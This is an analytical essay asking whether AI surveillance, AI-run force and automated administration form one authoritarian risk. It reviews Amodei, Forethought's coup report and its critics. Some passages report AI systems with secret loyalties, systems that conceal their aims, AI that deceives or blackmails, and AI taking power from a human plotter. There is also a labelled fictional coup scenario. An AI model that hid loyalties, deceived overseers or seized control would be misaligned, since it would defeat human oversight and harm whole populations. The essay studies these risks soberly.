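# AI-Enabled Authoritarianism: One Emerging Risk or Several Separate Worries

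## What is claimed, and what would make it one risk

AI-enabled authoritarianism is the use of artificial intelligence to concentrate political power, repress opponents or escape accountability, in any type of regime. Writers on the subject agree on many of the examples but disagree about whether they add up to one danger or several.

Passengers on the Moscow Metro can pay their fares through a face-recognition system called Sfera. Police have also used it to identify people who joined earlier anti-government protests and to arrest them before planned new ones, according to research described in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026). Officers still have to make these arrests, and they can refuse, stall or warn the suspect. In a hypothetical case where a leader commanded a force of armed drones that obeyed nobody else, no soldier would be there to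 refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

On the single-risk view, AI surveillance, AI-run force and AI-run administration share a cause and reinforce one another. Cameras find opponents, drones coerce them, and software does work that once required thousands of officials. A few people could then rule without the cooperation of many. On the contingent-links view, these are distinct problems, connected only by particular institutions and choices. A police department buys cameras to catch thieves, an army buys drones for a border war, and a welfare office buys software to save money. Whether one ruler ever uses all three together depends on who controls the budgets, who may share the data and which court can intervene.

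### The terms

The debate covers three uses of AI. The first is surveillance and information control, which includes face recognition, automated reading of social media, censorship and propaganda. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, reports that China's Sharp Eyes programme links more than 200 million AI-enabled cameras, a figure it takes from a 2019 publication. The second use is military and police force, from software that picks targets to weapons that fire without a human decision. The third is administration, where software scores, sorts and decides in place of officials. Barez and colleagues give the example of SyRI, a Dutch system that secretly scored people for the risk of welfare fraud.

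"Authoritarianism" has two senses that are often confused. Political scientists mostly use it for a type of regime, one with limited pluralism, limited competition or little accountability of the executive. Hybrid regimes fall between these and democracies, combining elections with serious abuse of power by incumbents. In the second sense, authoritarianism is a set of practices that any government can adopt. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) use this sense in *From Democracies to Autocracies* to compare six AI systems in six countries, and they draw six marks of authoritarian practice from the older literature. Three concern power and its limits: the executive monopolises force, oversight weakens or disappears, and the remaining safeguards are for show. The other three concern the population: the government controls and monitors information, intimidates people before they act, and excludes some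 groups from political life and legal protection.

This reference follows the practice sense, because otherwise a secret scoring system in the Netherlands would fall outside the subject by definition. But counting practices in every country can make a careless welfare office look like the first stage of a dictatorship. It also leaves a hard case, which is surveillance without a repressive purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Norway's government launched an invasive contact-tracing app, then switched it off after Amnesty International criticised it. Nobody seriously suspected the government of hunting dissidents. The definition above depends on what a government uses AI for, so an app like this one would not count, even if it ran on AI, until someone used its records against opponents.

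A democracy can give way to authoritarian rule by several routes. In a coup, a group that usually includes soldiers unlawfully seizes power from those who hold it, as the army did in Myanmar in February 2021. In a self-coup, someone already in office unlawfully seizes extra power, as President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did in 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's backing. In democratic backsliding, democratic institutions weaken gradually, usually at the hands of elected leaders and often by lawful steps. Backsliding is also common. Barez and colleagues cite the 2024 report of the Varieties of Democracy project, which rates political regimes worldwide and found 42 countries moving towards autocracy, many of them present or former democracies. Each route would involve different uses of AI. A coup depends on force at a decisive moment, so the drone force is directly relevant, whereas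 an elected leader who wears down institutions over ten years has more use for control of information and the civil service.

Checks and balances stand in the way on every route. These are the courts, legislatures, elections, lower levels of government, officials and outside bodies that can block or undo a ruler's decisions. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018), a report for Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' liberties, describes two cases from 2018 involving internet controls. Kenyan bloggers went to court against criminal penalties for spreading false news and won a suspension of the rules. Malaysian voters brought in a prime minister who had promised to repeal a new law against fake news. The report concludes that the slowness of checks and balances had protected some "semidemocratic" countries.

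### How a term for internet control became a claim about AI

"Digital authoritarianism" began as a phrase about the internet. In April 2011 Fredrik Erixon and Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, the directors of the trade-policy think tank ECIPE, published a study under that title. The press release, ECIPE's *Digital Authoritarianism* (2011), is about online censorship, mainly in China, and proposes a complaint at the World Trade Organization as the remedy. *The New Technological Rival of Democracy* credits the pair with the first use of the phrase and traces its spread to a hearing in the US House of Representatives and to Freedom House. That account is later and second-hand, and an earlier use may well exist. By the time of Shahbaz's report the phrase covered "extensive censorship and automated surveillance systems" on the Chinese model, with face recognition as one tool among many. *Digital authoritarianism*,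 a literature review by Roberts and Oosterom, found that many writers used this term and rivals such as "networked authoritarianism" without clearly defining them.

The focus shifted to AI itself in 2018 and 2019. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, published in January 2019, the political scientist Feldstein (2019) granted that autocrats also used hacking, biometrics and disinformation, but singled out AI because it "integrates and enhances the functions of other technologies". He developed his reasons in another article, *Artificial intelligence and digital repression*. AI makes surveillance cheaper, works well against challengers from outside the regime, and eases the ruler's dependence on subordinates who may not be loyal, which economists call a principal-agent problem. This last reason is a starting point for the single-risk view. A few months earlier, Dafoe (2018)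 had made a bolder claim that combined several technologies in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford. He listed "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk and linked it to advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and ubiquitous sensors and digital records. He warned that power could shift from publics to elites and above all to leaders.

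The present argument dates from 2025 and 2026. Forethought, a research organisation, published a report on AI-enabled coups in 2025. On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of powerful AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reported on it the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the essay's four tools of oppression as swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly groups AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber warfare, and states that there is "some chance" they will let a powerful totalitarian state make its rule permanent.

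Academic work on the subject has mostly been narrower. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a chapter subtitled "from state control to algorithmic despotism", counts three pillars, all within a single strand: information control, mass surveillance and a fragmented, isolated internet. Barez and colleagues, who use the phrase "AI-enabled authoritarianism", limit their survey to governments that watch their own citizens or control what those citizens can read. They exclude military uses, although they observe that military tools tend to migrate into policing, and they take no position on whether machine learning is a central cause of the worldwide turn towards autocracy. Sania and colleagues hold that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but can make them worse. Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025), in a review of research on digital authoritarianism, list how the practices affect one another as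 a question for future work. So the boldest claims about a combined danger come from people thinking about what AI may become, while most of the fieldwork covers one strand at a time.

### Four tests for one risk

Anyone who calls several hazards one risk is making more than one claim, and some of those claims can be true while others are false. The four tests below are this report's own.

Hazards may share a cause. A drought can lead to both wildfires and hunger, even if the fires never reach the crops, and ending the drought would relieve both. For AI, the candidate shared cause is that machines take over work for which rulers once needed many willing people. The rival explanation is that each strand has its own cause, such as fear of crime for the cameras, war for the drones, and a tight budget for the welfare software. The presence of AI in all of them is not enough to show that they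 share a cause.

Complementarity asks whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. A smoker who also works with asbestos runs a risk of lung cancer well above what the two habits would add up to separately. Write D for the danger that a set of AI uses adds to a country that has none, and S, F and A for surveillance, force and administration. The strands are complements if

D(S, F, A) > D(S) + D(F) + D(A).

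Nobody can measure D precisely, but the inequality shows what is in dispute. The single-risk view usually relies on a strong version of it, in which each strand has little effect alone. A ruler with perfect cameras still needs police who will act on the pictures, and a ruler with obedient drones still needs to know where to send them and needs somebody to collect the taxes. But the inequality can also be reversed. A ruler who can arrest every organiser before a protest forms has less use for a drone force. To that extent, surveillance and force are substitutes, and having both adds little to having either one.

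The three strands could also count as one risk if the same leaders acquire them at about the same time. If a bookkeeper forges cheques and pads the payroll in the same year, an auditor would open one file, even though neither fraud helps the other, because the same person used the same access to commit both. The auditor would open two files if two bookkeepers had committed the frauds ten years apart. A country where the interior ministry has had cameras for a decade, the army has a few semi-autonomous drones and the tax office still works on paper would fail this test, at least for now.

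Last, one remedy may work against several hazards. Different bacteria cause cholera and typhoid, but cleaning a city's water reduces both. The remedies proposed for AI-enabled authoritarianism do poorly by this test. A trade complaint of the kind ECIPE backed in 2011 could address some censorship and nothing else. Barez and colleagues call for techniques that protect personal data, tools that help citizens evade surveillance, and methods for explaining what a model did. Explanations could help a court with a welfare score as well as a police watch list, so that remedy applies to more than one strand, but none of the three determines who controls an armed drone. Independent courts and a legislature with real control of spending would be stronger candidates, but they protect against most abuses of power, so their usefulness here is little evidence that AI in particular has created a single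 hazard.

Complementarity is the most important of these tests for the single-risk view, because if it holds, anyone who studies the strands separately will underestimate the total risk. A shared remedy alone would be weaker support, since governments could adopt one policy without believing that the strands form a single danger.

### Two time frames

The two sides are often talking about different technologies. Feldstein wrote in 2019 about those then "coming into circulation", such as cameras that check faces against a database and programs that crawl social media for signs of opposition. Bernard likewise points out that the subject includes systems that have been in place for some time, as well as the newest language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Researchers can examine contracts, arrests and court cases to see what the systems already in use do.

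Dafoe, by contrast, wrote about "advanced AI", meaning systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. He imagined a laboratory close to superhuman ability in fields such as lie detection, cyber-operations, strategy and persuasion. Amodei has in mind AI that outperforms top human experts, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Claims about the political effects of such AI rest on argument, analogy with past rulers, and forecasts. Dafoe cited a survey in which the median expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade and about 25% within two decades, and he added that nobody knew how well calibrated those experts were.

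Each frame has its own typical mistake. One is to infer from the arrests on the Moscow Metro that a leader could rule without an army, though the Metro system still depends on police at every step after the match. The other is to treat a face-recognition system's errors as proof that no AI could ever replace a general or a tax inspector. Evidence about present tools bears on the more distant claim only through some account of what would carry over. Cameras and archived footage plainly would, since a government that installs a camera network today will still have both when more capable software becomes available. The border between the frames also moves as AI improves, so a statement about what AI cannot do needs a date.

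## The case that AI creates one connected risk

The fullest arguments for the single-risk view are in an AI executive's essay from January 2026 and a research report on coups from spring 2025. Both start from the observation that a ruler needs many helpers, who can refuse.

### Four tools in one pair of hands

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such AI could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

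Amodei's argument about tyranny depends on the claim that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. An autocrat who relied on AI would not face these limits. He states this briefly, assuming readers will accept it, before discussing the tools.

The most visible tool would be a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army abroad and follow every citizen at home. He concedes that the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. AI surveillance could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Propaganda would come from a personal AI agent that had years of knowledge about its user and could shape all of that person's opinions. The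 last tool is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", an AI named after the nineteenth-century German chancellor.

Each tool makes up for something the others lack. Amodei thinks propaganda could keep people loyal under a level of repression that would make most populations rebel, and he says the adviser could work out how best to use the other three tools. He does not spell out the same point for surveillance and drones.

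Amodei's reply to critics who trust nuclear weapons to deter conquest by drones undermines this picture of interlocking parts. He argues that AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a takeover might need only surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment that called for a nuclear response. If that second point is right, control of information is enough and the drones add little. The danger would still be grave, but it would come from one source rather than a combination.

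His better argument for treating the tools together concerns countermeasures. He says that defences such as using drones against drones, or better cyberdefence, would work only for someone with comparably powerful AI. Whether people can defend themselves against any of these tools therefore depends on who has that AI. Even if power were balanced between rival states, each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

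### Whom he fears, and what he would forbid

Amodei ranks the actors he fears, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already combines an autocratic government with high-tech surveillance. Democracies that compete in AI come second. Their laws and customs normally keep the army and the intelligence services from turning on the population, but AI tools that need very few operators could bypass those safeguards. Third are undemocratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize them. AI companies are last. They have the expertise and the users but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei runs an AI company himself and admits that the subject is awkward for him.

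He proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban two of the tools outright at home, mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He doubts existing American law is enough. A government could probably record every conversation on public streets without breaching the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and then use AI to turn the recordings into a map of citizens' loyalties. He supports new legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

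Autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses, so Amodei asks for caution and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". To see why the number matters, suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of n people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99ⁿ, which is less than one in 20,000 for a thousand people, about 37% for a hundred, and about 90% for ten. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch one another, and a ruler can often replace someone who refuses. But the example shows that even partial automation could greatly weaken the human check.

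Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject. The Decoder reported that when he published the essay, Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and its Claude models ran in classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir. US immigration authorities use Palantir to track down migrants. The Decoder's reporter thought this did not fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but that his products could help strengthen autocracy in the United States. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to influence regulation.

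Amodei justifies the defence work by arguing that democracies need AI to resist autocracies. He would also ban the sale of advanced chips to the Chinese government, which would handicap some of Anthropic's competitors. But he also asks the public to watch AI companies closely, and suggests that they promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. His commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to take particular care over the step from saying that autocracies must not lead in AI to saying that democracies may safely arm themselves with the same tools.

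### Who would command the machines

Amodei says little about how one person would come to control such tools. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, addresses that question. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyberattack. They also assume it could control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they considered this far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run one to ten billion copies, equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers, provided the software uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain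 does.

Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, but even coup attempts were rare in mature democracies. Forethought argues that soldiers in those countries stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so a plotter cannot find enough accomplices. Machines that took orders from one person would remove this difficulty. The plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

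The report describes three ways a few people could come to command enough AI. One is an AI workforce openly loyal to an institution's leader. "Loyal" here means only that the systems carry out the leader's instructions even where they conflict with the law. The researchers do not expect this by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to build systems that obey the law. But a head of state is often the army's formal commander, which provides a respectable reason to want obedience. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. Wars and other emergencies also leave less time for scrutiny.

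An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while advancing someone else's interests, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, because AI systems may take over much of the work of building new AI and leave few employees to notice tampering. Researchers have already built demonstration systems that conceal their real aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, however, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. It expects detection to improve along with deception, but worries that auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

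The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have far better AI than anyone else. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of AI models. Forethought expected the number of leading projects to fall as training costs rose, or if governments merged the projects. Inside each project, fewer people would have access to the most dangerous abilities, while a chief executive or head of state might insist on unrestricted use. Exclusive access requires less from the rest of society than the other factors do, because it can arise before any army or ministry has adopted AI on a large scale.

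In a scenario meant to show the three working together, the US government merges advanced AI development into a single project in 2030 and gives its director, the fictional Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The project builds an AI system that can improve itself, and Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside inspectors find nothing, because no other organisation has AI that is nearly as capable. The army then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks built on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

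At each stage, the people who might have stopped the director are gone or cannot see what is happening. The researchers who could have blown the whistle no longer work there, and the generals cannot override the robots. But the scenario requires five conditions. The government must run a single project with a commanding lead, let its staff go, fail to catch the hidden loyalty and hand much of the army to machines, and the director must want to rule. If each condition had an even chance and they were unrelated, the scenario would have a probability of about 3%. That figure would understate the danger of coups in general, because a large technical lead makes failed inspections more likely and because this is only one route. Forethought also describes coups through badly designed chains of command, hacking of military AI, and a secret private build-up of weapons.

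Another scenario needs no robot army and comes closer to linking the three strands. A head of state with sole use of superhuman AI wins landslides with carefully targeted messages, watches the population and selectively prosecutes opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can meaningfully oppose him. He relies on both control of information and automated administration. Forethought also links this to military force, arguing that a leader who has already removed checks on his power by such means would find it easier to insist that military AI obey him.

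### Power without a coup

Hadshar has since widened the argument. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that extreme concentration of power could arrive without any dramatic end to democracy. Her account has three dynamics, one of which is deliberate power grabs and another economic. Employers and governments need people's cooperation because people can sell their labour and nobody can confiscate their ability to work. If AI did all valuable work, people would lose that leverage. A government could live on revenue from the AI industry and ignore its citizens, as some oil states do, and rich owners could turn money into labour by paying for more copies of the AI.

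The last dynamic is the loss of public understanding. Events might move too fast for anyone to follow without AI filters, which might be biased, or powerful people might deliberately confuse the public. Hadshar is mainly concerned that the three dynamics reinforce one another. Citizens without economic leverage are less able to resist, and confused citizens do not notice what they are losing, which makes a power grab easier.

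She described to Qureshi a United States that still holds elections. Parties use AI systems run by large technology companies to choose candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the most generous state handouts wins, and most voters are content. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

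This version has little to do with drones or police. It also requires more capable AI than Forethought's scenarios do, because a few battalions of robots might be enough for a coup, whereas workers lose their leverage only if machines can do nearly everything that employers pay for. Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview, she would expect concentration to stay within the historical range. She acknowledged that almost everybody would lose from extreme concentration and so has reason to prevent it, but argued that institutions may react too slowly, other crises will compete for attention, and rising investment returns may buy off many of the people best placed to object.

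Other writers reach similar conclusions from different starting points. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues that AI weakens democracy in five linked steps: it isolates people, distracts and misinforms them, impoverishes them, watches them, and finally automates violence against them. In *Into the darkness?*, Bertram (2026) starts from the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed and from governments that have weakened human rights and criminalised protest, and fears "endless tyranny". *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the former European Commission official Paul Nemitz and his co-authors trace today's concentration of wealth and power to three decades of weak regulation. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns that autocracies could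 use AI to tighten control, and that in democracies it could concentrate power in companies and the state.

The breadth of support shows that people outside AI companies share the fear. It is weaker evidence for a single cause, since Bertram and Nemitz put much of the blame on politicians and legislators. The foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands considers relations between states. In a book he edited on AI and geopolitics, reviewed by Alnajar, he concludes that stability in an age of human-level AI will depend on American advantage. This is close to Amodei's hope for a democratic lead, and it doesn't explain what would keep the leading state in check at home.

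### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, and they differ over details. The following premises are enough to reach the single-risk conclusion.

1. Rulers have depended on many people to watch, coerce and administer a population, and some of those people have refused, stalled or leaked. This is an observation, although how much repression the refusals have prevented is far less certain.
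2. AI will be able to do this work as well as skilled people can, including the physical part. This is a forecast.
3. Governments and armies will hand much of the work over, because rivals do, because it saves money, or because leaders prefer machines to officials. This is also a forecast.
4. The machines will obey one person or a small group even against the law. This combines a forecast about institutions with an assumption about engineering, namely that somebody will be able to make very capable systems reliably obedient.
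5. Some leaders will take the opportunity. The evidence for this is observed but indirect. Kaire (2026) cites the V-Dem Project's finding that 41% of the world's population live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, which shows that many rulers want more power and leaves open what AI would add.
6. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and citizens will lack comparable AI or will act too slowly. This is a forecast.
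7. Surveillance, force and administration by machine are more dangerous together than the sum of their separate dangers. This is an assumption, for which the writers offer scenarios and no measurements.

If all seven steps hold, the single-risk view is right. The argument would still be alarming without its last step, the claim about joint effects. If leaders really could replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines, they could rule without much consent whether or not surveillance and force strengthen each other. The last step is needed only to show that the danger is a single risk, so refuting it does not show that the danger is small. Likewise, evidence that AI could run an army does not show that the strands are connected.

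Some people who accept most of the rest of the argument object to its premises about obedience. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* points out that the machines would still need engineers, and the ruler would then depend on those engineers.

### The ruler who loses power to the machine

AI developers may fail at alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Amodei writes that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and lists deception and blackmail among the behaviour already seen. Some people who replied to Forethought's report therefore objected that a person who seized power through AI might soon lose it to the AI. In that case, the human dictatorship would be brief and the lasting danger would be rule by machines.

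Forethought answers that the risk of a coup exists whether or not alignment works. If it works, someone can align the AI to himself instead of to society. If it fails and nobody notices, a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems take power themselves. Only an obvious failure offers some protection, because few people would attempt a coup using AI systems that plainly did not follow instructions.

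In the discussion that followed, those defending the report added that a plotter is in an unusually bad position to keep control, because he must trust AI with the decisive force and cannot easily recruit people to supervise it, since most people would oppose what he is doing. If the AI nevertheless handed power back to him, that would suggest that alignment had gone well. This reply is reasonable within its limits, but it does not support the premise that machines will reliably obey. It replaces a prediction of stable one-man rule with a prediction that something very bad would happen in either case. It also makes the risk harder to define, because a leader who believes he is in charge, but whom the AI keeps in place only while he is useful, is hard to classify as either a human tyrant or a figurehead.

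### How the argument fares on the four tests

A shared cause is the easiest of the four tests for the single-risk view to pass, because every version of the argument starts from AI replacing the people rulers needed. Present technology also provides some support for a common cause. Barez and colleagues find that face-recognition networks, systems that delete social-media posts and software that predicts crime share four features: they take in huge amounts of data, their reasoning is opaque, they make decisions automatically, and no human takes part in those decisions. Their examples all come from surveillance, information control and policing, so the finding does not extend to armies. In some places people still act on the results, as the police do on the Moscow Metro.

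Forethought claims that its three risk factors complement one another, making a coup more likely than if they were independent, but it does not fully support this claim. Suppose, as a made-up example, that exclusive access arises in 10% of possible futures, and that hidden loyalties arise in 50% of those futures but in only 10% of the rest. Both then occur in 5% of futures, compared with 1% if exclusive access did not affect the chance of hidden loyalties. This raises the total danger as long as having both is worse than having exclusive access alone.

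That condition is easy to meet and less strict than complementarity. The three factors also describe who commands the AI, whereas the three strands of surveillance, force and administration describe what it does. Forethought therefore has a good case that control over AI tends to keep concentrating once it starts to, but a weaker one that cameras, drones and automated offices multiply each other's effects. Hadshar's claim that poverty and confusion weaken resistance doesn't directly concern the strands either.

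Forethought and Amodei both expect the capabilities to arrive together. Forethought argues that once AI can automate AI research, progress may speed up so much that AI becomes skilled at weapons design, persuasion and cyberattacks at around the same time. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" that has all these skills from the start. But a government still has to buy or build the systems, connect them and train people to use them, and ministries do this at different speeds.

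The case for one connected risk is weakest on a common remedy, as Forethought's own proposals show. Its report lists eight candidate rules for the use of AI and notes which route to a coup each would block. Only two apply across the routes, one requiring AI systems to follow the law and the other giving many people access to AI for general intellectual work and strategy. The others address particular dangers, such as hacked weapons or a single supplier of military AI. Amodei would likewise ban domestic use of two of his four tools and put safeguards on the others. Hadshar told Qureshi that she leaned towards measures that help in several scenarios, such as public fact-checking tools and access to the best AI for legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, but she was deliberately uncertain about priorities.

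The proposals also conflict. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, and thinks a democratic coalition that dominated powerful AI could contain autocracies. Forethought thinks a large lead by one project is among the most dangerous conditions for a coup, and opposes merging the leading projects unless other risks require it. The leading democracies could try to satisfy both by keeping several independent developers. But the coalition's lead over China would then depend on companies and governments that have their own reasons to concentrate control.

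## The case that these are separate worries with contingent links

Amodei and Forethought disagree about how many leading AI developers there should be, but both expect powerful AI to favour whoever controls it. Their critics doubt that this outcome is inevitable. Some study Chinese censorship, some study protest and democracy, and some are computer scientists who think AI will spread through society about as slowly as electricity did. They reject different steps of the single-risk argument, but most accept that AI already helps governments repress people.

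### What social media taught

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex asked two scholars of Chinese information control, Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Molly Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, about Amodei's fear. Pan answered that no new technology favours either citizens or governments from the start. Her evidence was social media. People called it a liberation technology in its early years, and the Arab Spring seemed to prove them right. It did help people coordinate, but democracy did not follow. Pan thinks the more important change was cheaper publishing, which greatly increased the amount of information and fragmented audiences.

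She expects AI to cut the cost of producing information to almost nothing, but she does not claim to know what will follow. People's attention will still be limited. Even the gain to censors is uncertain, because a government can use AI models to read more posts while other people use the same models to write more.

Roberts agreed that both governments and activists had used social media well at times. She expects a similar cycle with AI, in which dissidents learn what the surveillance picks up and change their behaviour, the government watches more closely, and the dissidents adapt again, until at some point the surveillance itself causes a backlash. Ordinary habits can also interfere with surveillance. On a visit to China, Pan saw that most women were wearing masks against the sun. She put this down mainly to vanity, but thought the masks would also hide their faces from the cameras.

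Both scholars see ways for citizens to use AI. Roberts suggested that AI could do some of the work of the Chinese civic organisations that the state has largely crushed, such as searching government documents for evidence to use in court against a local authority. Pan pointed out that Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so users can remove some of their political restrictions.

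Roberts also conceded that the analogy with social media is weakened by one difference. Social media scattered information among millions of authors, but AI is concentrating it in a few sources again, as when there were only a handful of television channels. China can block ChatGPT and control the models that most Chinese people use instead. Pan described asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for ticket prices and opening times at a section of the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, DeepSeek deleted all of it. She said that if people come to use a few models both to write and to learn about the world, whoever controls those models will have a great deal of influence.

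The claim that technology has no built-in direction holds for technology in general, but when asked about censorship in China now, Roberts said that technology favours the state. She also found AI surveillance frightening, because governments used to be limited by how many watchers they could recruit, train and supervise, and she said that elections, the rule of law and the separation of powers "have no substitutes in AI". Neither scholar denies the danger, but both reject the idea that its outcome is settled.

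They say less about whether the danger is a single one, since they discussed censorship, propaganda and surveillance, which all belong to one strand. The cat-and-mouse argument also works only if citizens can respond to each new form of control. A dissident can cover her face or choose different words, but it is harder to say what a crowd could do against armed drones, and the history of social media doesn't help answer that. One of Pan's remarks even suggests a link between the strands. She called control of the models the fundamental question, because a Chinese or American supplier could cut off any government that relied on its models for surveillance. If the same government ran its tax office or its army on those models, the supplier would have leverage over these too.

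### Where governments adopt it, and how

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an essay for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that the political effects of AI depend on the capacity of a country's institutions, the strength of its civil society and how its government adopts the technology. They describe AI as a layer that adds speed, scale and adaptability to older tools such as biometric databases, internet filters and payment systems.

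They grant that much of China's system works as its builders intended. Dissidents find it much harder to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang the state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. But Chinese people have kept protesting, and by one count more often than before. Carrozza and colleagues explain this partly by what people protest about, such as unpaid wages and polluted rivers. Surveillance makes organising harder, but it does not resolve these grievances. Censorship can also draw attention to what it hides, because people who see a popular post vanish may conclude that something important has happened.

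Their other explanation, which they present as a possibility, is that citizens who know the state watches them and shapes what they read come to trust it less. Earlier research found that people with less trust protest more, so the tools of control might produce some of the discontent they are meant to prevent. The researchers also acknowledge that surveillance may be preventing other protests, in which case the number of visible protests understates its effect.

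China built its controls over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. A government without that apparatus can now buy some of the capability ready-made. For countries already moving towards autocracy, Carrozza and colleagues judge AI to be "on balance more enabling than constraining". Because they emphasise context, they worry more about some places than others, and they see the greatest risk in hybrid and semi-democratic regimes.

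Dependence on institutions only partly supports the contingent-links view. If a ruler has already captured the courts, nobody can stop him from misusing cameras, police weapons and welfare scores. Weak institutions would then be the shared cause and AI would only supply the tools, so the contingent-links view would be right about the cause. But somebody living in that country should still expect the three abuses to arrive together, and would be unwise to prepare for only one. Carrozza and colleagues themselves describe one link between strands in China, where transport, payment and "smart city" systems feed data to the surveillance apparatus, so that little separates public services from monitoring.

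### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the forecast that governments will soon hand much of their work to machines. They class AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that a long series of stages separates what AI can do from what it does to society, and that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into a product, people and organisations decide to adopt it, and its use spreads as firms, laws and habits change.

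Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric factory. Nearly 40 years passed after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station before electricity showed up clearly in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay with AI. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

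Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are costly. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior to inform decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic sold hospitals a newer, more complex tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who has yet to spot the illness.

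Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. They put more trust in audits, in monitoring that calls in a human when something unusual happens, and in giving each system only the access it needs than in having a person approve every decision, which they think usually turns that person into a rubber stamp. They predict that a growing share of human work will be directing and checking AI, and that businesses will want this because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

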